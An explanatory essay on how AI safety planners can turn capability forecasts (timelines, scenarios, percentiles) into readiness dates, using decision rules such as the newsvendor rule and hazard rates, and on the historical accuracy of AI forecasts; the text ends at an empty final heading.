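# How safety planners should use forecasts of AI capability: scenarios, ranges and point estimates

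## What kinds of AI forecast are there, and what do safety planners need from them?

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given time. Safety planners are the people in governments, AI companies and research funders who decide how to prepare for AI risks. They consult these forecasts because some protections take years to build, and nobody knows how soon they will be needed. The forecasts that get the most attention are timelines, which estimate when AI will reach a named level of capability. Often that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently.

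A government may want a team that can respond when AI systems begin to carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. Ministers must find the money, recruit specialists, clear them for secret work and rehearse with the people who run hospitals and power grids. If all this takes three years, a government that decides at the end of 2026 will have its team at the end of 2029. The time between deciding on a protective measure and having it work is the lead time.

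The government's decision depends on the chance that the capability arrives before the team is ready, rather than on the year in which it arrives. If T is the date of arrival, t the date of the decision and L the lead time, this chance is P(T < t + L). The government also needs some idea of how much harm each error would do. A late team leaves the hospitals undefended, while a team that stands idle for ten years loses its budget and its best people.

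### Forms and uses

The simplest forecast is a point estimate, a single number or date such as "AGI by 2030". It is usually the median of a distribution, which gives a probability to each possible date. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival, and the median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Timeline distributions are heavily skewed toward later dates, because AGI could take a century but cannot arrive before today. The most likely single year can therefore fall well before the median. If a forecaster allows some chance that AGI never arrives, the distribution has no finite average date.

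A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability, which planners use to test their plans. The best-known example, AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows one path from the AI of that year to AI that automates its own research. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. The dates roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began, but his median then moved to a later date, and many journalists still reported 2027 as a firm prediction.

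How a planner uses a forecast is a separate question from what form it takes. To schedule recruitment, a planner has to choose a date, but that date need not be the forecast's median. A government that will accept only a 10% risk of being late should have its team working by the 10th percentile. A planner dividing a budget between measures that produce results in two years and measures that take fifteen needs more of the distribution, because the shares depend on how much probability falls in each period. Testing a plan may not require probabilities. The planner checks the plan against several scenarios, looks for where it fails, and tries to make it robust, meaning that it does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

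A forecast can also prompt planners to review their assumptions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that planners who assume AGI will arrive late should reconsider once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. These signs resemble capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability, set in advance, that call for a specified protective measure.

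Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, argue that planners should use forecasts mainly to build scenarios. They point out that defence ministries prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The argument fits deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on which model to use to estimate them. It fits less well when a government has a small budget and must decide which of six alarming scenarios to prepare for.

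### Where the forecasts come from

In expert surveys, many AI researchers answer the same questions. The respondents know the technology firsthand, and repeated surveys show how their views change. But rewording a question can shift the answers by ten or fifteen years, and none of the respondents has a track record of predicting AGI.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many people. Metaculus has been well calibrated on short-term questions with clear answers, meaning that its stated probabilities have matched how often the events happened. AGI is a harder case because the platform must first turn it into criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower target probably makes the platforms' forecast dates for AGI earlier than those from surveys.

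Other forecasters extend a trend. The research group METR measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it may have doubled faster lately. But nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI, or even to full automation of programming.

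For this reason the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update added another trend, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In Kokotajlo's middle estimates, the factor was 2 in August and its excess over 1 doubles every five months. He put the factor at 20 for the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. To get there, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If the factor was only 1.04 in August, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the growth takes 44 months and the date moves to 2030, so uncertainty about this one measurement can shift the forecast by about two years.

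In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam distrusts the time-horizon trend for a different reason. He interprets data from inside OpenAI and Google as showing that the tasks AI can manage are far shorter in messy real work than in METR's tests, and that the gap is growing.

Models based on computing power typically start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and project when AI developers will have as much. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median around 2050, and analysts who put newer data into such models get dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them can move the forecast by decades. Scenario writers draw on all of this and work forward from the present, asking at each step what would plausibly come next.

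### How far current forecasts spread

Kokotajlo has a reputation for forecasting early dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in March 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord set out Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

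Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were at odds with ours.

Either milestone can serve, for now, as a proxy for the capability that the response team must meet. Kokotajlo's March figures put the chance that it arrives before the end of 2029 between 27% and 50%. Ord gives about a 10% chance within three years and 20% within five, so his chance of arrival by then is between those two figures. The two medians are eight years apart, but a government that takes the danger seriously has reason to start recruiting under either forecast.

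Kokotajlo has since changed his dates. On 5 November 2026 METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models.

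Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, published a new forecast five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, still put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, when the response team would be one year into its three years.

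These dates depend heavily on the METR report, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in it as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

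The group has also revised its forecasts in both directions before. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The first revision, of four years, was longer than the government's entire lead time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that forecasters in general underestimated the pace of progress over the past 18 months.

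Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2023 the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060. That 13-year shift is more than four times the government's lead time. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose first results came out in November 2025, expected AI to have sizeable effects on society by 2040.

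| Forecaster | What arrives | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Within one to two years | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development | Lifland and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
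| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many | Median about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
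| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

### What exactly arrives

The 2023 survey produced both 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years within one profession. One of the two explanations Sarma and colleagues offer is that full automation of labour requires deployment across the economy as well as capability, and deployment is slow. Slow deployment can hardly account for the whole gap, because American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity, and software spreads faster than electric motors did.

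The other explanation is that people react to the wording. The survey defined the earlier milestone as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, such machines could fill every occupation too. Perhaps the phrase "every task" leads people to give earlier dates than "all labour" does. If so, much of the 69-year gap comes from the wording rather than from disagreement about AI.

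An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because AI may be widely deployed only years after it becomes capable. Forecasts also differ in the conditions they are based on. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government considering limits on AI development cannot treat those dates as predictions of what will happen under its own policy.

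Even with shared definitions, the forecasters would still disagree. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and their medians differed widely, although their distributions overlapped a good deal. People can also expect the same scores on AI tests but disagree about what the scores show. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

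The response team needs a forecast of autonomous cyberattack, which none of the milestones in the table quite captures. AI well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion, and could do harm before it is widely used. A labour ministry can watch employment and productivity, and will probably have longer to react. The choice of milestone affects what planners recommend. In war games in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they believed they had.

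## What goes wrong when a safety plan rests on one date?

If the government recruits its cyberattack response team to be ready by the median forecast date, the team has an even chance of being late, and quite possibly no minister decided that this risk was acceptable. The median is a best guess about when the capability will arrive, based only on the evidence about AI. The best date to be ready also depends on the consequences of being early or late.

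### From a forecast to a readiness date

Let c be the loss from each year the team stands ready before the capability arrives, mostly salaries and the other work its members could have done. Let k be the loss from each year the capability exists without the team, measured as the damage the team would have prevented. Let F(d) be the probability that the capability has arrived by date d.

Now let the government postpone readiness from date d by a month. With probability 1 − F(d) the capability has still not arrived, and the government saves a month of c. With probability F(d) it is already there, and the government pays a month of k. Postponing is worthwhile as long as

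c × (1 − F(d)) > k × F(d).

As d moves later, F(d) rises, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. Expected cost is lowest where they meet, which is where

F(d) = c / (c + k).

The argument only requires comparing one date with the next, so it still works when a forecaster thinks AGI may never arrive and their distribution therefore has no average date.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after the seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop loses $15 on every Christmas ornament it has to mark down in January and forgoes $25 on every one it could have sold but did not stock. The shop should keep adding to its order until the chance of selling one more ornament falls below 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5%. If it ordered only its best guess of demand, it would ignore the fact that each missed sale loses more money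 than each unsold ornament.

If being a year late is nine times as bad for the government as being a year early, c/(c + k) is 1/10, and the team should be ready at the 10th percentile. If the two are equally bad, the team should be ready at the median. Planning on the median therefore treats a year without a defence as no more harmful than a year of paying idle staff. The table applies the rule to the two distributions that Forethought published in March 2026.

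| A late year costs | Be ready by the | Kokotajlo's distribution | Ord's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times an early year | 10th percentile | 2027 | about 2029 |
| 4 times an early year | 20th percentile | 2027 or 2028 | about 2031 |
| the same as an early year | 50th percentile | 2030 | 2038 |
| one ninth of an early year | 90th percentile | after 2050 | about 2126 |

The medians are eight years apart, but the 10th percentiles differ by only about two. To be ready by the 10th percentile with a three-year lead time, the government should have started in 2024 if it believes Kokotajlo and in early 2026 if it believes Ord. If it planned around the medians instead, it would start in 2027 or 2035, and its officials would have good reason to spend months arguing over which forecaster to trust.

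The 10th percentile has also moved less than the median, since a date that is already close has little room to move earlier. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028, which puts all their 10th percentiles no later than 2027, where Kokotajlo's already was. But in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

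Kokotajlo and Ord were forecasting slightly different things, so their agreement on the early date is only approximate. If Ord's transformative AI is the harder target, he would presumably give a somewhat earlier date for Kokotajlo's, which would narrow the gap further. The agreement also depends on how much more damage a measure does if it comes too late than if it comes too early. If the damage is equal, the forecasters are eight years apart again, and the government needs to know which of them is right.

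Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts also imply different answers about how much to pay for speed. A government that starts at the end of 2026 has already missed both dates, and its team will be ready at the end of 2029. Finishing a year sooner saves roughly k × F − c × (1 − F), with F taken around that time. Suppose k is nine times c. On Kokotajlo's March figures, F is between 27% and 50%, so the saved year is worth between 1.7 and 4 times the cost of an idle year. On Ord's figures, F is below 20%, so the saved year is worth at most the cost of one idle year. Governments should therefore pay a good deal extra for recruits who already have clearance only if they believe Kokotajlo's forecast rather than Ord's.

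### Where the costs come from

The factor of nine is an assumption, and much of the dispute about early preparation is over how large this factor is. In Sarma and colleagues' account, k is large and c is small. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems may go into use without safeguards. If it comes in 2050, a government that prepared early has built evaluation laboratories and hired technical staff too soon, but they are useful anyway.

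The opposing argument is that c is larger than it looks. Badly designed rules burden start-ups more than established companies, hold back open-source development and can hamper the use of AI for defence. These harms are easy to leave out because nobody can count the research that a premature rule discouraged. Sarma and colleagues add that a planner can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe in the tail of the distribution. The formula has the same weakness, because as k grows without limit, c/(c + k) falls to zero, and under it the planner should be ready immediately whatever the forecast.

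Advocates and opponents of early action can both be right about different measures. An idle response team costs its salaries, while a licensing law that comes ten years too soon may hold back useful research for ten years. The same forecast can therefore justify having the team ready by the 10th-percentile date and the law by the 40th. An argument for preparing the team that early does not justify passing the law equally early, although advocates of early action sometimes treat all preparation as if acting too soon did the same harm in every case.

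A planner who cannot estimate k and c directly can start from a readiness date and calculate the ratio it implies, k/c = (1 − F)/F. A government that believes Kokotajlo's March figures and accepts being ready at the end of 2029 is acting as if being a year late were between 1 and 2.7 times as bad as being a year early. Ministers may find it easier to say whether they agree with that ratio than to choose a percentile.

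A planner may be right to prepare for powerful AI by a date that a forecaster thinks is too early. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. A planner who accepted the 6% should still have planned to be ready by then if being ready a year late was more than about sixteen times as bad as being ready a year early.

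### When being late is a catastrophe

So far we have assumed that harm grows in proportion to delay, so a team that is three years late allows three times as much harm as a team that is one year late. Some harms don't grow this way. If the capability lets an attacker destroy something irreplaceable in its first weeks, a team that is a month late is no more able to prevent the loss than one that is ten years late.

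Call the cost of that single loss K. Keeping the team ready for a year costs c, and it prevents the loss if the capability arrives during that year. Readiness is then worth paying for in any year in which

h > c / K,

where h is the chance that the capability arrives in that year, given that it has not arrived already. Statisticians call h the hazard rate. It replaces the cumulative probability F in the decision.

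If the loss is as bad as fifty years of paying for the team, the threshold is 2% a year. Kokotajlo's March distribution had a 10% chance of arrival within the first year, and Ord's 10% chance within three years comes to about 3.5% a year. Either forecast justifies having the team in place already. If the loss is as bad as twenty years of paying for the team, the threshold rises to 5%. Kokotajlo's figure still exceeds it, but Ord's does not until about 2029, when it rises to nearly 6%.

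The government can also use this version to decide when to stop. Half of Ord's probability lies after 2038, but it is spread over so many years that the average chance falls below 2% a year. If nothing had happened and the forecast had not changed, the government should disband the team at some point after 2038, even at the lower threshold. Neither a median date nor a 10th percentile shows how long to keep a defence running.

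### Why the average date misleads

Planning for the average arrival date instead of the median can also leave a team badly timed. Suppose the capability will arrive in either two years or ten, with equal probability, and that each year a team is early carries a loss of c, while each year it is late carries a loss of 9c. A team that plans for the average, six years, will be either four years late, a loss of 36c, or four years early, a loss of 4c, so its expected loss is 20c. A team that is ready in two years will be either on time or eight years early, so its expected loss is 4c, one-fifth as much.

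The general result is Jensen's inequality. If a cost function g is convex, meaning that it curves upward or bends like a V, then the average of g(T) over the possible dates T is at least as large as g at the average date. The government's costs form a V with one steep arm, and the average date falls at the bottom, so calculating the cost at that date gives zero.

Planning on a single growth rate causes the same problem. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of two hours, which is equally likely to double every four months or every eight. After two years the horizon is either 128 hours or 16 hours, with an average of 72. A planner who uses the average doubling time of six months gets 32 hours, or about four working days. The government would then have a 50% chance of facing systems that can do more than three working weeks of an expert's work, with a defence designed for four days' work.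 Mowshowitz makes the same point about the November forecasts, where small differences in acceleration produce large differences in dates.

### When one number is enough

There is an important exception to all this, and economists have relied on it since the 1950s. Suppose that the cost of missing the date grows with the square of the error and is the same in both directions. Then the expected cost is proportional to

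E[(d − T)²] = Var(T) + (d − E[T])².

The variance of T does not depend on d, so the best d is the mean, E[T]. Two forecasts with the same mean therefore lead to the same decision, even if one is far more uncertain. Herbert Simon proved in 1956 that this holds for a whole sequence of decisions, provided costs are quadratic and the system responds linearly to each decision. Henri Theil generalised the result in 1957. Economists call the property certainty equivalence, because the planner can replace each uncertain quantity with its mean and proceed as if it were certain.

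Certainty equivalence suits a factory that loses about as much by making slightly too many goods as by making slightly too few, but it suits AI safety badly because the whole case for preparing early is that the two errors are unequal. It also requires the mean, which forecasters of AGI rarely publish. Ord's percentiles imply a mean of 2042 or later, at least 16 years away. A planner who used that date would be ready at least 13 years after Ord's 10th percentile.

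A single number is also enough when the distribution is narrow relative to the lead time. If a company knows to within a month or two when its next model will finish training, and its security upgrade takes two years, choosing a different percentile moves the deadline by less time than the upgrade is likely to run late. Kokotajlo's March interval covered more than two decades and the response team's lead time is three years, so the team does not meet this condition.

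Another reason not to worry is that some decisions are easy to reverse. A ministry that assigns two analysts to AI cyberattacks can move them elsewhere next year, so it loses little if it acts on a poor guess. It could not undo a purpose-built laboratory or a statute as easily.

A range of forecasts is most useful when the decision is the same across all of it. The various methods in the November update by Lifland and colleagues give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. A three-year project that begins now would finish after all of these dates, so the choice of method cannot affect when to begin. Ord faced a similar decision about writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, which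 may well be enough to make it his best project. If he had looked only at his median of 2038, he would have overestimated the book's value but probably still have written it.

Sarma and colleagues take this reasoning too far when they call the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They are right that the decision to begin is the same for both years. But a team that is ready at the end of 2029 is in time for an arrival in 2030 and at least two years late for one in 2027. If the arrival is in 2027, the government also needs a stopgap, such as an emergency contract with private security firms, and it has to decide whether to pay for one before it knows which year is right.

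### In defence of a date

Those who want a single date have a good reply, which is that nobody can recruit staff, order equipment or sign a contract for a probability distribution. A finance ministry wants to know what it is paying for and by when, and a parliament wants to know who is responsible if it isn't delivered.

Governments already run one large safety programme on fixed dates. They are replacing the encryption that a powerful enough quantum computer could break, though nobody knows when such a machine will exist. In the United States, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Manufacturers can use these dates to work out what they will be able to sell and when. By contrast, a joint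 statement by three American agencies on 2 December 2026 urged critical industries to speed up but, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes, gave no specific timelines. A bank that wants to comply therefore has to work out its own timeline.

The same programme shows that a date alone leaves out the reasons for choosing it. Britain's cyber agency tells large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The final American deadline is five years earlier, although the two allied governments are preparing for the same machine. They may expect it at different times, or one may accept a higher risk of being late, but planners can't tell which from the dates alone. An American agency that had spread its work evenly from 2026 to 2035 now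 has to do more than twice as much each year to meet the earlier deadline.

The date when the machine arrives may be the wrong one to plan around. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so a secret that must last ten years needs protection ten years before the machine exists. In the week of the joint statement, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The approach poses no practical threat yet, and *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger. But even an accurate forecast of quantum computers would not have helped planners prepare for it. The NSA now stresses that organisations must be able to swap one algorithm for another,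 and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness. It makes a wrong choice of algorithm easier to reverse, though less so for algorithms built into hardware.

Dates can also coordinate people. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that manufacturers, investors and governments planned around. But the chip makers were scheduling something they built themselves. Safety planners control when their own defences are ready but not when AI arrives, and a shared arrival date may encourage AI developers to race toward it. The analogy therefore favours a shared date for having defences ready.

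### Using a chosen percentile as the date

Most of this defence applies just as well if the date is the 10th percentile. Recruiters can work toward 2029 as easily as toward 2038. At the end of 2029, an auditor can check whether the team exists and has rehearsed with the hospitals, whether or not AI has arrived. That is a better test of a planner than whether a forecast came true, because the planner could not influence when AI arrived.

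Naming a year makes a forecaster accountable, because anyone can see it pass. Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all and then restates it precisely enough for events to prove it wrong. A readiness date set at the 10th percentile can't be used to hold a forecaster accountable in this way, because it should pass without an arrival nine times in ten if the forecast is right.

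Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the time to start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some complaints in 2027 because of the AI 2027 scenario. A government that announces "2029" without explaining that the date is probably too early may lose its credibility nine years sooner than one that announces Ord's median.

The budget is harder to defend with any single number. On Ord's distribution, a team ready in 2029 would have an even chance of still being idle in 2038. If the money lasts only until 2034, the team will more likely than not disband before anyone needs it. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it presumes that the crucial events will come later than 2027, and equally bad if it fails when 2027 passes without them. A readiness date deals with the first problem, but to deal with the second, the government needs the later part of the distribution,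 or at least a second date until which the funding must last.

Publishing the percentile and the cost ratio along with the date would also make it harder for ministers to change the plan to suit themselves. Ord fears that ministers who hear that the range is wide will choose the timeline they like, just as a mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year might carry on as if it won't. If a government has committed to the 10th percentile, a new forecast changes the date by a known rule, and a minister who wants a later date has to argue openly that being late would do less harm than the government had assumed.

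However, the rule has to use the right distribution, and the AI Futures Project's recent distributions leave out any deliberate slowdown. If a planner thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival beyond the planning period, the probability of arrival by any date in that period falls to 70% of the published figure. The planner's 10th percentile date is then about the same as the published 14th percentile date.

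A harder problem is that early percentiles depend on the tail of the distribution, where forecasters have the least evidence and rely heavily on judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 was too high, and cut it to 60% by hand. The model also gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that this had probably happened at Anthropic. METR's estimate is rough, and forecasters who make many predictions will see some 4% events occur. But a government that had used the model to find its 10th percentile would have been relying on the kind of small probability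 that the model seems to have got wrong.

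## How accurate have forecasts of AI capability been?

The 4% forecast that seems to have gone wrong came from one model, but researchers have by now compared well over a hundred forecasts of AI with what happened. Nearly all of these predicted quantities such as test scores, revenue and computing power, at most a few years ahead. The only AGI forecasts that can be scored so far are those whose dates have passed without AGI, and all of them were wrong. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because it prevents anyone from checking whether AGI forecasters are well calibrated.

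### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to judge predictions of when AI with roughly human abilities would arrive. From 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, they used the 95 that included a timeline for this. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.

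The predicted arrival dates for AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied were commonly fifty years apart, so they could conclude that many of the predictions were bad without knowing when AI would arrive. They also tested two old jokes about the field. The first is that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this idea because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 by non-experts gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, which they took as weak evidence that the joke is true.

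Armstrong and Sotala could not test the accuracy of the predictions directly. Fifteen had already failed, and these resembled the rest in how many years ahead they placed AI, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because of selection bias. Suppose that in 1980 ten people predicted AI for 1990, 2000 and so on up to 2080. By 2012 three of them have failed, but these are bound to be the three who gave the earliest dates, so their failure is no reason to doubt the person who said 2040.

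The paper also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, their sorting had grouped experts who gave no reasons with non-experts who listened to experts. AI Impacts did not redo the analysis with the correct sorting, but when it plotted AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others separately, the groups looked fairly different. Even a correct comparison would have shown only whether experts and non-experts gave similar dates, not whose dates were more accurate.

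Published predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believe. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds, in the same data, that people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The six predictions from before 1980 were probably the most premature. But Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the 1970s, and most of the computer scientists among them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted his whole survey as one prediction. The belief that early AI researchers all expected thinking machines within a generation therefore comes in large part from the few who published dates.

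### A revised forecast has not been scored

In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, then to 2042 in a later survey. Accuracy can only be measured against an outcome, so these revisions don't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong by 13 years and then by another five. If such machines arrive in 2060, the first forecast will have been right and each revision will have made it worse.

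Revisions to forecasts still carry some information. Someone who expects to raise a probability next year has reason to raise it now, so a good forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. When the median moves earlier twice in a row, the respondents may have been slow to react to news. But two moves are weak evidence, and a new survey may reach different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this last problem by asking the same 264 experts and superforecasters the same question twice, nine months apart. Superforecasters are generalists who have forecast unusually well on earlier questions. Both groups rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06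 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people had changed their minds, most of them only slightly, but nobody can check until 2040 whether they were right to do so.

Forecasts also move later. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone than AGI, did so between 2025 and 2026.

The institute's date for AGI is also hard to score because it is conditional. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The experts therefore give AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their overall median is somewhere in the later 2050s. Scoring the forecast as "experts expected AGI by 2050" would misstate it.

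### Test scores

Forecasters can learn much sooner whether they were right about scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years.

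The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. It rose to 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made them look more overconfident than they were. But Steinhardt also paid a group of experienced forecasters who had no such limit, and the score AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

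Timing made the forecast error on MATH look worse. A new model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a score can jump by 43 points in a day, a single error is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate progress.

The contest also asked how accurately image-recognition systems would classify pictures that someone had tampered with. Forecasters predicted 70.4% accuracy, but the result was 66.6%. They had underestimated progress in capability and overestimated progress in security, which is an unwelcome combination for a safety planner.

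A year later, Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low, but the MATH and MMLU results both fell well within the distributions the Metaculus community had forecast in July 2022.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were already known.

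| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the specialists' forecasts by about 65 to 1 (the product of the ratios between the two columns). But the questions are far from independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them, so the table is closer to one piece of evidence than four.

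Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists were more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Planners who looked only at the AI questions would therefore trust the specialists more than the full results justify.

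Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. The choice of questions favored the formula somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with forecasters' views on the long-term risks, so planners can't use the results to decide whose estimate of those risks to believe.

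### The 2026 forecasts

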